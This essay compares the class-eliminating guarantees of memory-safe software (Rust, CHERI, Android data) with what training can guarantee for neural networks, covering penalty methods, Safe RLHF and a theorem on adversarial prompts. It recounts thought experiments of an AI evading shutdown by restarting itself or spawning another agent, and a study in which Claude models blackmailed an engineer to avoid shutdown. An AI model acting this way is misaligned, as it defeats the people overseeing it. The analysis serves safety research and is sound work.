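# Construction-time invariants and trained neural networks: what can be guaranteed, and how

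## The argument and the concepts it uses

A construction-time invariant is a property that holds on every input for everything a building process can produce, because the process cannot produce anything that lacks it. For example, no program in ordinary Java can read memory beyond the end of an array, whoever wrote it and whatever data it receives. Software engineers have used such invariants to eliminate whole vulnerability classes, each made up of all the flaws that share one cause. Class elimination differs from patching, in which engineers repair flaws one by one as people find them.

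A recurring argument in AI safety starts from this history. Neural networks acquire their behaviour through training, and nobody knows how to train a network so that it cannot deceive its users, in the way that a Java program cannot read outside an array's bounds. Developers can find particular failures and train against them, but repairing every known failure would not prove that the whole class of failure is gone.

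*Security Mindset*, a 2022 essay by a professional security tester, contains an early version of the argument. The tester examined one organisation's web applications every year and always found cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Each time, the organisation wrote a more elaborate filter against the latest attack string, and the tester found another string that got through. Encoding the output correctly would have prevented these attacks. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, reaches a similar view from general engineering. Engineers trust a device beyond its test cases because they have a compact theory of how it works. Worden imagines a multiplier that is only a huge table of unexplained multiplication facts. If it passes 120 tests, its owner knows only that it works for those 120 pairs of numbers, and Worden thinks tests of a large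 neural network are no more informative.

### Three times to secure a property

An invariant is a statement about all cases. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, a technical report from Google, defines a program as safe, relative to a list of erroneous behaviours, if no possible execution shows any of them, even when an attacker chooses the inputs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, put the idea formally. Let X be the set of all possible executions of a program M, and let D be a test that any single execution passes or fails. Then

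M satisfies the policy if and only if D(χ) holds for every execution χ in X.

One bad execution breaks the policy, and no sample of good ones establishes it.

Engineers can secure such a property when they build the program, when they check it afterwards, or while it runs. Reading item number *i* from a list can illustrate all three. In the programming language Rust, an index is an unsigned integer, so the program's construction rules out negative indices without a check by the programmer. Whether the index is too large usually depends on data that arrives later, so Rust compares it with the length of the list at the moment of reading and raises an error if it is out of range. If a language does neither, engineers can still test the finished code, but tests can miss serious flaws. Rebert and Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design*, describe a severe flaw in code for WebP images that survived extensive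 fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs), although the fuzzing had reached 97.55% of the relevant file. Formal verification is a much stronger check on a finished program. It uses a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, an exact statement of the required property, on all inputs in a stated set.

The distinction between building and checking needs some care, since a compiler's type checker also inspects text that a programmer has already written. Its result is a construction-time invariant because no program gets through the compiler without passing, so the guarantee extends to programs that nobody has written yet. The drawback is that the checker rejects some harmless programs.

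Hamlen and colleagues show why enforcing some policies on programs requires a trade-off. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever write to the part of a disk that starts the computer, because that question is as hard as the halting problem. A checker can instead enforce a stricter rule that is decidable. For the policy "the program eventually stops", it could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps, but it would then reject good programs that take longer. For the disk policy, a monitor avoids rejecting good programs by watching each program run and intervening just before a forbidden write. The monitor usually slows the program down, and it may discover the problem halfway through a job.

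### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that, unlike ordinary software, a deep learning system learns a task from data rather than following instructions written by hand.

Training sets the weights. The developer first picks a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed, and moves the weight a little in the downhill direction:

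new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss at θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together and η is the step size.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and outputs *w* × *x*, and its one training example says that the input 2 should give 6. With squared error as the loss and *w* = 1 at the start, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. If the learning rate η is 0.1, the first step moves *w* to 2.6 and the loss drops to 0.64. The next step takes *w* to 2.92, and later steps bring it close to 3, a value no one entered by hand. Nothing limited the network's output on other inputs either. For an input of 50 it now outputs about 150, and if any output above 100 is dangerous, the loss did not account for that.

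A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the computer samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. A user's prompt changes only the input text, not the weights set in training.

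Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the model as a function M: V^C → Δ(V), from sequences of C tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary V. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The network's final operation, the softmax, turns arbitrary scores into probabilities that, in exact arithmetic, are all greater than zero. Plain sampling can therefore produce any possible string, whatever the weights are. Many products drop the least likely tokens before sampling, but a token's probability has no direct connection with harm.

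The developer of such a model chooses the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations), the training data and the loss, and the search sets the billions of weights. For a large model, pre-training on billions or trillions of examples yields a base model, and post-training then adjusts it, partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The argument calls into question the procedure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as typical, in which developers alternate between post-training techniques and tests until the results show that the model meets their specifications.

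### The argument in four steps

1. Software engineers eliminated vulnerability classes by enforcing invariants.
2. An invariant needs a property that someone can state exactly and a mechanism that enforces it.
3. Training supplies neither for behaviour such as "does not deceive".
4. So repairs to observed failures need not add up to the absence of the class.

The historical claim in step 1 has good support, within limits. Google (2024) describes reactive patching as only the first generation of the industry's response to memory-safety flaws, and Kern reports that safe libraries and types have nearly eliminated cross-site scripting and SQL injection (input that a database executes as a command) at the company. *Security Mindset* reports that years of looking yielded scalable ways to eliminate only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. Kern also distinguishes failing at a program's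 specific job from making an error common to many programs, such as running a stranger's text as code. Invariants have worked well against the common errors but have seldom shown that a large program does its job. The record of compilers, types and hardware therefore supports step 1 for recurring, well-defined failures, and it would be unfair to demand more of a network than software has delivered.

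Step 2 is less obvious than it looks, because much depends on how exact the property is at the outset. In the case of SQL injection, the requirement that a query "has been safely constructed" is too vague for a machine to check. Kern instead requires every piece of the query's text to come from the developer, for example from the program's own source code, which a type checker can enforce. This stricter condition forbids some harmless queries, but any query that satisfies it is free of the flaw. Engineers can therefore start from a vague property if they find an exact one that implies it and rules out few harmless cases. Whether such a substitute exists for "does not deceive" is probably the central question in the dispute. The question also matters for prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document or message as if its user had written it, and where the analogy with SQL injection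 is most tempting.

The work of Nazeri and colleagues is good evidence for step 3 on the question of exactness. They define a set of undesired answers but say that listing its members is not feasible in practice, so they use an oracle that labels text as harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a blacklist of tokens, a trained classifier or human moderators. Any proof against such a specification is subject to the oracle's mistakes. Enforcement can be soft or hard. A soft penalty is a term in the training objective that discourages violations without forbidding them, while a hard constraint is a condition that the output meets on every input, whatever the weights are. Penalties for bad answers are soft. Nazeri and colleagues accept that alignment training makes undesired outputs much rarer, but deny that it can guarantee their absence.

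*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an agent made of a fixed language model coupled to a general computer. It shows that no algorithm can predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems to be intractable in general. Agents that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. These results matter for certifying agents in advance, but they do not settle step 3, because they do not separate networks from software. Ordinary programs face the same kind of undecidability. Engineers got around it there with stricter rules and monitors, but networks lack an agreed stricter rule for the behaviour in question.

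Worden goes too far in the other direction in claiming that nobody can deduce any general property of a neural network across a set of inputs. Researchers have made significant progress in verifying feedforward and convolutional networks, as Nazeri and colleagues acknowledge, and some properties follow from an architecture alone. Both kinds of result count against an unrestricted version of step 3, but not against a version limited to deception, unless deception can be expressed in terms that these results cover.

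Step 4 concludes only that repairs *need not* suffice. Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, gives a reason to expect that sometimes they won't. Suppose an AI deletes its shutdown code because being off would hinder its goals. Its programmers penalise deletion, and it writes a function that restarts it after shutdown. They penalise operating after shutdown, and it builds a separate agent to carry on its work. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* generalises this. If X scores best and a penalty excludes X, the next-best option may be a very similar X′ that escapes the penalty. These are thought experiments about a system that searches hard for the highest score, not measurements of any trained model. The yearly scripting attacks are better evidence, though in those cases the attacker did the searching.

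Two considerations weigh against this argument. Retraining changes many weights at once, so repairing one failure may also remove related failures that nobody has seen. But it may equally disrupt something that worked, and the argument depends only on the lack of a guarantee. Engineers can also discover an invariant by patching. *Security Mindset* describes how the software industry tried many wrong fixes for cross-site scripting before people understood the right one.

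The conclusion also does not cover anything outside the network. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes agents that express their intended actions as code in a version of Scala 3, whose compiler rejects code that forges access rights or exceeds its permitted effects. The compiler applies the same checks whether a careful engineer or a misaligned model wrote the code, and in tests on two agent benchmarks the restriction caused no significant loss in performance. Even if steps 1 to 3 all hold, small trusted systems around a network, and verified components that check its outputs, can still guarantee something narrower than the network's intentions. Removing a dangerous capability is a different response, which tries to take away an ability that a failure would require, and statistical assurance offers only a bound on how often failures happen.

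### Every accepted program, every setting of the weights

Rebert and Kern call a language rigorously memory-safe if arbitrary code in its safe subset cannot violate memory safety. The guarantee covers every program the compiler accepts, including careless and malicious ones. For a neural network, the architecture corresponds to the language and the weights to the program, so a comparable guarantee must hold for every setting of the weights.

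The one-weight network shows the difference. If we change its output from *w* × *x* to the smaller of *w* × *x* and 100, the output cannot exceed 100 for any *x*, whatever *w* training produces.

Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, proves a less trivial property of the same sort for networks that turn a sequence of symbols into a path on a surface. A small network generates the segment for each symbol, and fixed code joins the segments end to end. The output for two sequences in a row is therefore the two separate outputs joined together, D(w₁·w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂), for every value of the parameters and every length of sequence. Architecture can also rule out a desirable property. Sargsyan proves that no setting of the weights lets standard softmax attention satisfy this equation while also treating sequences with the same meaning as equivalent.

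| What the claim covers | Software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One finished object, some inputs | A test of one program | An evaluation of one trained model |
| One finished object, all inputs in a stated set | Formal verification of one program | Verification of one set of weights |
| Everything the process can produce, all inputs | Every program the compiler accepts | Every setting of the weights |

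The three times at which engineers can secure a property also apply to neural networks. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes layers that give zero probability to forbidden outputs, such as text that breaks a grammar, as well as monitoring at run time and verification after training. The choice matters when a developer keeps updating a model, because a proof about one set of weights no longer applies after the next round of fine-tuning, while a property of the architecture still holds.

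These different kinds of guarantee can be compared by asking which property each one covers, which inputs and weights it holds for, and which assumptions it depends on.

For a memory-safe language, the property is the absence of certain invalid reads and writes, the range is every input to every program in the safe subset, and the assumptions are that the compiler is correct and that any code outside the subset is sound. The parts that must work correctly for a security property to hold are called the trusted computing base. For Sargsyan's networks, the range is just as wide, but the property concerns only how segments combine, so a badly trained network will still combine bad segments correctly. A certificate from Nazeri and colleagues concerns the probability of an answer that the oracle labels harmful, for one set of weights and one fixed prompt, and it assumes that the oracle labels correctly.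 Their main technical contribution is a lower bound on this probability. It can show that a model is dangerous, but a low value does not show that a model is safe.

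## How compilers, types and hardware rule out a class of bug

Use-after-free is one of the classic vulnerability classes in C and C++. A program asks for a piece of memory, gives it back, and then goes on using it. By that time the memory may hold something else, perhaps data that an attacker chose, so the program may leak a secret, crash or run the attacker's code. In C the bug can be as short as this:

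```c
int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));  // ask for room for one number
*p = 7;
free(p);                       // give the memory back
printf("%d\n", *p);            // read it anyway
```

A C compiler will build this program, perhaps with a warning. Real cases are harder to spot, because the `free` and the later read may be in different files, and their order may depend on what a user clicks.

### Ownership and borrowing

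Rust excludes the bug with a few rules that its compiler checks before the program can run. Every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory automatically at the end of the block of code that declares the owner. Handing the value to another variable or to a function moves the ownership, and the old name stops working. This is the C program again, in Rust:

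```rust
let p = Box::new(7);   // p owns a number in memory
drop(p);               // ownership moves to drop, which frees the memory
println!("{}", p);     // error: borrow of moved value: `p`
```

The last line doesn't compile, so there is no program to attack.

Moving ownership around all the time would be tedious, so Rust also lets code borrow a value through a reference, written `&`. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, explains that the compiler works out a lifetime for each reference, meaning the stretch of code in which it is valid, and rejects the program if a reference could outlast the thing it points to. A second rule allows either any number of read-only references to a value at once or a single reference that can change it, but never both. That rule may seem to have little to do with freeing memory, until one looks at a growing list:

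```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];     // first borrows from the list v
v.push(4);             // error: cannot borrow `v` as mutable
println!("{}", first);
```

A list occupies one block of memory. When the block is full, `push` copies the list into a larger block and frees the old one, which would leave `first` pointing at freed memory. C++ programmers regularly make this mistake in code that never calls `free` directly.

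### What a soundness theorem covers

A type system is sound if every program it accepts really does keep to the rules it is meant to enforce. A type soundness theorem states this exactly, for a mathematical model of the language. Let D be a test that an execution passes if it never makes an invalid memory access. The theorem then has this form:

if the checker accepts M, then D(χ) holds for every execution χ of M.

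The usual proof has two parts. The first shows that an accepted program either has finished or can take a legal next step. The second shows that after any such step, the rest of the program still satisfies the rules. Together they imply that no execution, however long, reaches an illegal access. The proof covers every program the rules accept, so researchers need to do it only once, and they have done it for simplified models of Rust. The theorem applies to programs written entirely in the safe part of the language, provided that any library they call meets its own safety requirements.

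The compiler also rejects some harmless programs. If the programmer had reserved room for ten numbers in `v` beforehand, the `push` would not move the list and `first` would stay valid, but the compiler would report the same error. It checks the call using the declared type of `push`, which records only that the function may change the list. A more precise checker could accept this case, but because of the undecidability that Hamlen and colleagues describe, any sound checker that either accepts or rejects every program will reject some other safe program.

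Ruling out bugs this way makes engineers' work harder. *Rethinking Toolchain Design for Rust* (Song and Chen) describes Rust's philosophy as rejecting all suspicious code, and lists Rust's steep learning curve among the problems. The alternatives have drawbacks too. Java has no `free`, and a garbage collector reclaims memory once nothing can reach it, which takes time while the program runs. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) describes Fil-C, a newer way to compile C and C++ that adds garbage collection and tracks which memory each pointer may reach. Programmers using Fil-C don't have to satisfy a borrow checker, but a mistake can then halt the program while a customer is using it.

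An invariant can also make other defences unnecessary. Once the Chromium browser's QR code generator was in Rust, Google removed its sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage a compromised program can do), and the generator ran 20 times faster.

### Guarantees in the processor

Hardware can enforce an invariant even on programs that never went through a careful compiler. In one old attack, the attacker sends machine code to a program as if it were ordinary data, then uses a memory bug to make the processor jump to it. Modern processors let the operating system mark regions of memory as non-executable, and will not run instructions from those regions, whatever the program does. This rules out running injected code from data memory, as long as the markings are right. The memory bug remains, however, and attackers learned to exploit it by chaining together fragments of code already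 in the program.

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, changes how pointers work. An ordinary pointer is only a number, so a program can turn any number into a pointer. A CHERI capability is a pointer that also carries the limits of the memory it may reach and the operations it permits. A hidden one-bit tag marks it as genuine. Instructions can narrow a capability's limits but never widen them. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and any later attempt to use it as a capability stops the program.

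Bounds alone don't prevent use-after-free, because a stale capability still has a valid tag and covers the same block. Systems built on CHERI therefore use software to hold freed blocks back from reuse until a sweep through memory has cleared the tag of every capability that points into them. A stale capability may read the old contents until the sweep clears its tag, but it can't reach data from a later allocation. These checks give the same result every time, whereas memory tagging and address randomisation leave the attacker some chance of success.

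### The Android record

The best-known evidence of what such rules achieve at scale comes from Android, where Google began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android for 2019. Google gives the share of Android vulnerabilities that were memory-safety bugs in 2019 and 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives the share for 2025.

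| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | 36, projected from 27 by September | 24% |
| 2025 | no count given | below 20% |

The number of these flaws also fell, by more than 80%, so their share didn't shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common. The same figures imply about 290 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2019 and 150 in 2024. Flaws with other causes therefore rose from roughly 70 to 115 while the code base was growing.

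No comparable share for 2026 has appeared. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) gives no breakdown by cause. This class of bug has not disappeared, though. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) reports that the 85 flaws in Google's notes for the following release included one that could let a video decoder write outside its memory.

Rust's compiler explains only part of the decline. Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, and an invariant on new code doesn't remove flaws from old code. Old code improves as people find and fix its flaws. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. In a simulation of a code base that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch languages, memory-safety flaws dropped sharply even though the amount of unsafe code grew.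 The invariant kept flaws out of new safe code, while patching removed them from old code.

Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. Google describes this as a more than 1,000-fold reduction. One vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even with five more in the same Rust code, the ratio would still exceed 800. A more serious concern is that people have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code.

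Vander Stoep also reports that developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review. The comparison uses changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers. However, teams choose which projects to write in Rust, so the language may not explain all of the differences. Even so, these results help explain why engineers accept a compiler that rejects some good programs.

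### Where the guarantee stops

The one flaw in Google's count, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, an image library written in Rust. It was a buffer overflow in unsafe code, which could let the program write past the end of a block of memory. In Rust, the keyword `unsafe` marks a block that may perform a few extra operations, such as following a raw pointer whose validity the compiler does not track. Most of the compiler's checks still apply inside the block, but the programmer must ensure that the extra operations are safe. Google caught the flaw before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because it surrounds large blocks with inaccessible pages, and an overflow that hits one crashes the program.

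Vander Stoep argues that an operating system needs unsafe code to talk to hardware and existing C libraries. Rust's standard library also depends on it. The `push` in the earlier example is safe to call, but it uses unsafe code internally. The people who write such functions have to make sure that no caller can misuse them, and they sometimes fail. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports on several bugs that researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab found with an AI-powered scanner. Programs with no unsafe code of their own could trigger some of these bugs. One recurring cause was unsafe code that relied on user-supplied functions being correct. For instance, a sorting routine might assume that the user's comparison function gives consistent answers.

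Such bugs also occur outside the standard library. According to Georgia Tech, an earlier tool called Rudra found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs in 43,000 Rust packages. Song and Chen examined 70 memory bugs in ten applications, and only one was entirely in safe code.

The compiler can also be wrong, because a soundness theorem is about a model of the language, while the compiler is a large program that people wrote. Owen describes a hole, reported in October 2026, that had been there for 11 years. The compiler lets a short-lived reference into a data structure declared to hold only references that stay valid for the whole run of the program. The Rust project says that exploiting the hole takes deliberately malicious code.

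Weeks later Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), a study of how well language models find such errors. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), the company asked its model Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and the attempt instead produced several dozen counterexamples. One is a five-line program that takes a reference into an array but frees the array's contents while still computing the element's position. Rust's maintainers count about 178 similar issues still open.

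How much these holes matter depends on who writes the code. An honest programmer is unlikely to stumble on a flaw that went unnoticed for 11 years. But a hostile author can look the holes up, so the absence of `unsafe` is not a reliable security boundary for code from strangers. The same concern applies to schemes, such as the Scala agents described earlier, that rely on a compiler to contain code written by a possibly misaligned model.

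Finally, the property is narrow even when the guarantee holds. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* distinguishes the absence of undefined behaviour, which is enough for memory safety, from full correctness, which also requires the program to compute the right thing and meet its security requirements. In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) gives the example of a programmer forgetting to check that only administrators can open the administrators' page. This mistake is possible in any language, and the compiler can't catch it because it has no information about who should be allowed in.

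### The objection that software guarantees are partial too

One could object that these exceptions undermine the comparison between software and neural networks. If the standard example of an invariant comes with unsafe blocks, compiler bugs and a list of things it doesn't cover, then perhaps software has no real guarantees either, and networks are no worse off. Some programmers already dispute the software guarantees. Sarnacki mentions that the creator of Fil-C calls Rust memory-unsafe because of its `unsafe` keyword.

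Vander Stoep answers a version of this objection by citing the density figures. That reply isn't enough for the comparison with networks, because a developer can also make a network's failures much rarer by training it further. A better reply is that reviewers can list the unsafe blocks, where the remaining flaws can be, and concentrate on them. These blocks contain about 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 of its 5 million lines. At the historical density of C and C++, that much code would hold around 200 memory-safety flaws, and Google has found one.

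Stronger tools are also available for unsafe Rust. In *Kani*, Tautschnig, Adam and colleagues present a model checker that can prove that unsafe code is free of certain errors, although *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* points out that it does not detect data races or violations of Rust's rules on overlapping pointers. Everyone who uses the compiler shares its holes, which is alarming, but one repair protects every program that developers rebuild with the new version.

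A memory-safety guarantee rules out bugs such as use-after-free, and a bug of another class, such as a missing administrator check, does not bring them back. The guarantee does not reduce those other classes. Android's record fits this description, since its memory-safety flaws fell steeply while its other flaws did not. Invariants have therefore not made software safe in general, but they do let engineers rule out a class of bug everywhere except in places they can name. Nobody can currently do this for deception in a large neural network, where nobody knows how to mark off the few weights that would need checking.

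## Why a training objective does not bind the trained network

Rust's compiler rejects a program that breaks its rules, but gradient descent never rejects a set of weights. Developers usually discourage a behaviour by adding a soft penalty to the loss. A problem with one unknown shows how much such a penalty can enforce.

### What a penalty enforces

Suppose the task is to make (x − 2)² as small as possible subject to x ≤ 1. Without the condition the answer is x = 2, and with it the answer is x = 1. A penalty method drops the condition and charges for breaking it:

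minimise (x − 2)² + λ · max(0, x − 1)²

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, and max(0, x − 1) is the amount by which x exceeds the limit. Above the limit, the slope of this expression is 2(x − 2) + 2λ(x − 1). The minimum lies where the slope is zero, at

x = (2 + λ) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 10 the minimum is at 1.09, and with λ = 100 it is at 1.01. No finite λ brings it to 1, because the excess is always 1/(1 + λ). A squared penalty is almost flat just past the limit, so a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the loss, while the original objective still pushes x upwards. A larger λ also makes the minimum harder to reach, because gradient descent settles there only if its step size is below 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.01 when λ is 100.

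Whether a penalty leaves a small violation depends on its shape. If the penalty is λ · max(0, x − 1), without the square, the slope of the total loss just above the limit is λ − 2. Once λ reaches 2, going past the limit always increases the loss, and the minimum is at exactly 1. Optimisation specialists call this an exact penalty. A soft penalty can therefore have a minimum that fully meets the condition, so the violation left by the squared version is not the main reason to distrust penalties in training.

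An exact penalty guarantees the constraint only at the minimum, which training rarely reaches. With λ = 10 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent starting from x = 1 moves to 1.2, then to 0.36, 0.69 and 0.95, and then passes the limit again at 1.16. Smaller steps shrink these swings, but developers of large models stop training when the budget runs out or the test results look good enough, without checking that the weights are at a minimum.

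The loss is also an average over examples. If the limit matters in only one training example in a thousand, while the pull towards 2 is present in all of them, the penalty enters the average with weight λ/1000 and becomes exact only when λ reaches 2,000. A rarer case needs a larger weight, and a developer can't choose a weight for a case that nobody has thought of.

A penalty also does not enforce a limit on inputs that training never samples. The one-weight network described earlier outputs about 150 for an input of 50, and any output above 100 is dangerous. Suppose the developer adds λ · max(0, w·x − 100) to the loss. On the only training input, 2, this term is zero for every *w* up to 50, so however large λ is, gradient descent takes the same steps as before and the network still outputs about 150. Certified training extends the penalty from single examples to small regions around them.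 A projection layer avoids the problem by moving any forbidden output to the nearest permitted value.

### Constrained training bounds an average

Developers can also train a model to maximise helpfulness, with harmlessness as a constraint. This approach builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the first model to score well with it. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and counted an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One network learned a reward R for helpfulness, and another learned a cost C, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

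The condition they started from is C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every training prompt x and every answer y that the model may give. Because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this, they replaced it with a condition on the average:

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

E stands for the expected value over the prompts and the model's answers, and d is a safety margin that the developer sets. To enforce the condition, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty weight that changes during training. Training alternates between adjusting the model to lower −E[R] + λ · (E[C] + d) and updating λ. The second update raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is below the limit. In the one-number problem, this kind of search ends at x = 1 with λ = 2, the same weight at which the linear penalty became exact, so the developer doesn't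 have to guess the weight.

Even when the search succeeds, the constraint covers only the average cost. If d is 0, then 99 answers with a cost of −1 can offset one answer with a cost of +50, because the average is −0.49. Dai and colleagues intend d to control how often harmful answers occur, but it limits that frequency only weakly. If the cost model never gives a value below −m, Markov's inequality, a basic result about averages, guarantees only that the share of harmful answers is at most 1 − d/m. With m = 10 and d = 5, up to half of the answers could be harmful. The cost is also a trained network's estimate. Even so, three rounds of the method made Alpaca-7B, a small open model, both more helpful and less harmful in the judgement of human raters.

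Later work has given this approach stronger mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two algorithms with convergence proofs. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to keep every policy (the model's whole way of choosing answers) that runs during training within the constraints with high probability, including the perturbed versions tried out to collect feedback. In the standard framework for such problems, a policy is acceptable if its expected total cost stays within a limit, so it can still give a harmful answer occasionally.

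Some researchers instead learn a boundary around safe behaviour and enforce it while the model runs. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn flat boundaries around a safe region of the model's internal activations, and push the activations back when they cross one. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use curved boundaries and a technique from control engineering that, under its assumptions, keeps a system inside a safe region once it is there. Their method made attacks on several models succeed much less often. However, they learn the boundary by ordinary training, which penalises a network b for each safe activation it scores below 0 and each unsafe one it scores above −ε. The labels are also coarse, because every token of a harmful answer counts as unsafe. Tran and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends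 on whether the learned boundary captures the intended property, so the strict rule enforces only what the network learned from a soft penalty.

### Why no token has probability zero

The softmax adds another limit, because its formula never yields exactly zero. For a token *i* with score zᵢ, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Softmax computes each token's probability from the exponential of its score, which is always positive, so training can make the probability small but never zero. With two tokens scored 10 and −10, the second has a probability of about two in a billion. When the correct token in a training example is not token i, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to token i's score zᵢ equals its probability pᵢ. This gradient therefore shrinks as an unwanted token becomes less likely.

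A nonzero probability does not mean that an output will ever appear. Ten tokens in a row with a probability of two in a billion each have a combined probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, so nobody will ever see that text. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token's probability even rounds to zero if its score is more than about 104 below the highest one. Moderately rare answers are a more practical concern. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance per conversation should appear about 100 times in 100 million conversations. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, so an attacker can search for a prompt that makes an unlikely answer likely.

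### Behaviour Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions such a prompt must exist. They call their framework Behaviour Expectation Bounds. A function B scores any text from −1 for bad behaviour to +1 for good, and a model's behaviour is the expected score of the text it produces. They then write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

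P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The theorem treats the model's output distribution as a mixture αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is a badly behaved component whose expected score is at most some negative number γ, and P₊ is the rest. The weight α may be tiny but must be above zero. The theorem also assumes that each further sentence helps to tell P₋ from P₊, by at least β on average. Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the model's expected score as close to γ as an attacker likes. The required prompt length grows with log(1/α) and shrinks as β grows.

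The proof relies on Bayes' rule, with the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. A sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, so after *n* such sentences the odds are roughly

α/(1 − α) · e^(βn).

If α is one in a million and β is 2, seven sentences bring the odds to about even, and ten raise the bad component's share above 99%. If alignment training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about four more sentences. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that RLHF may sharpen the contrast between good and bad behaviour, which would increase β and so reduce the number of sentences the attacker needs.

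Splitting the model into two components assumes very little, since anyone can put all the harmful texts into P₋ and the others into P₊. The stronger assumption is that the two stay distinguishable however long the text already is, which doesn't follow from non-zero token probabilities. The proof treats the prompt as text that the model might have produced itself, but in a chat product the prompt comes from a user, and developers train models on conversations in which hostile users receive refusals. If the good component predicts hostile messages as readily as the bad one does, those messages barely shift the odds between the components. The required prompt could also be longer than the model accepts, and the theorem gives no practical method for finding it.

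Given these objections, the theorem does not show that any particular product is breakable. It does explain why making a behaviour rarer may protect poorly against someone who chooses the input. Adversarial prompts still work against aligned models, which fits that explanation but doesn't confirm the theorem's assumptions.

### How far training carries

The loss does not determine how a trained network behaves on new inputs, though networks often behave sensibly on them. How far a correction generalizes is therefore an empirical question.

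*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined why earlier Claude models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the main cause was that safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat, while the dilemmas had the model acting through tools. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three tests, for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

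| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

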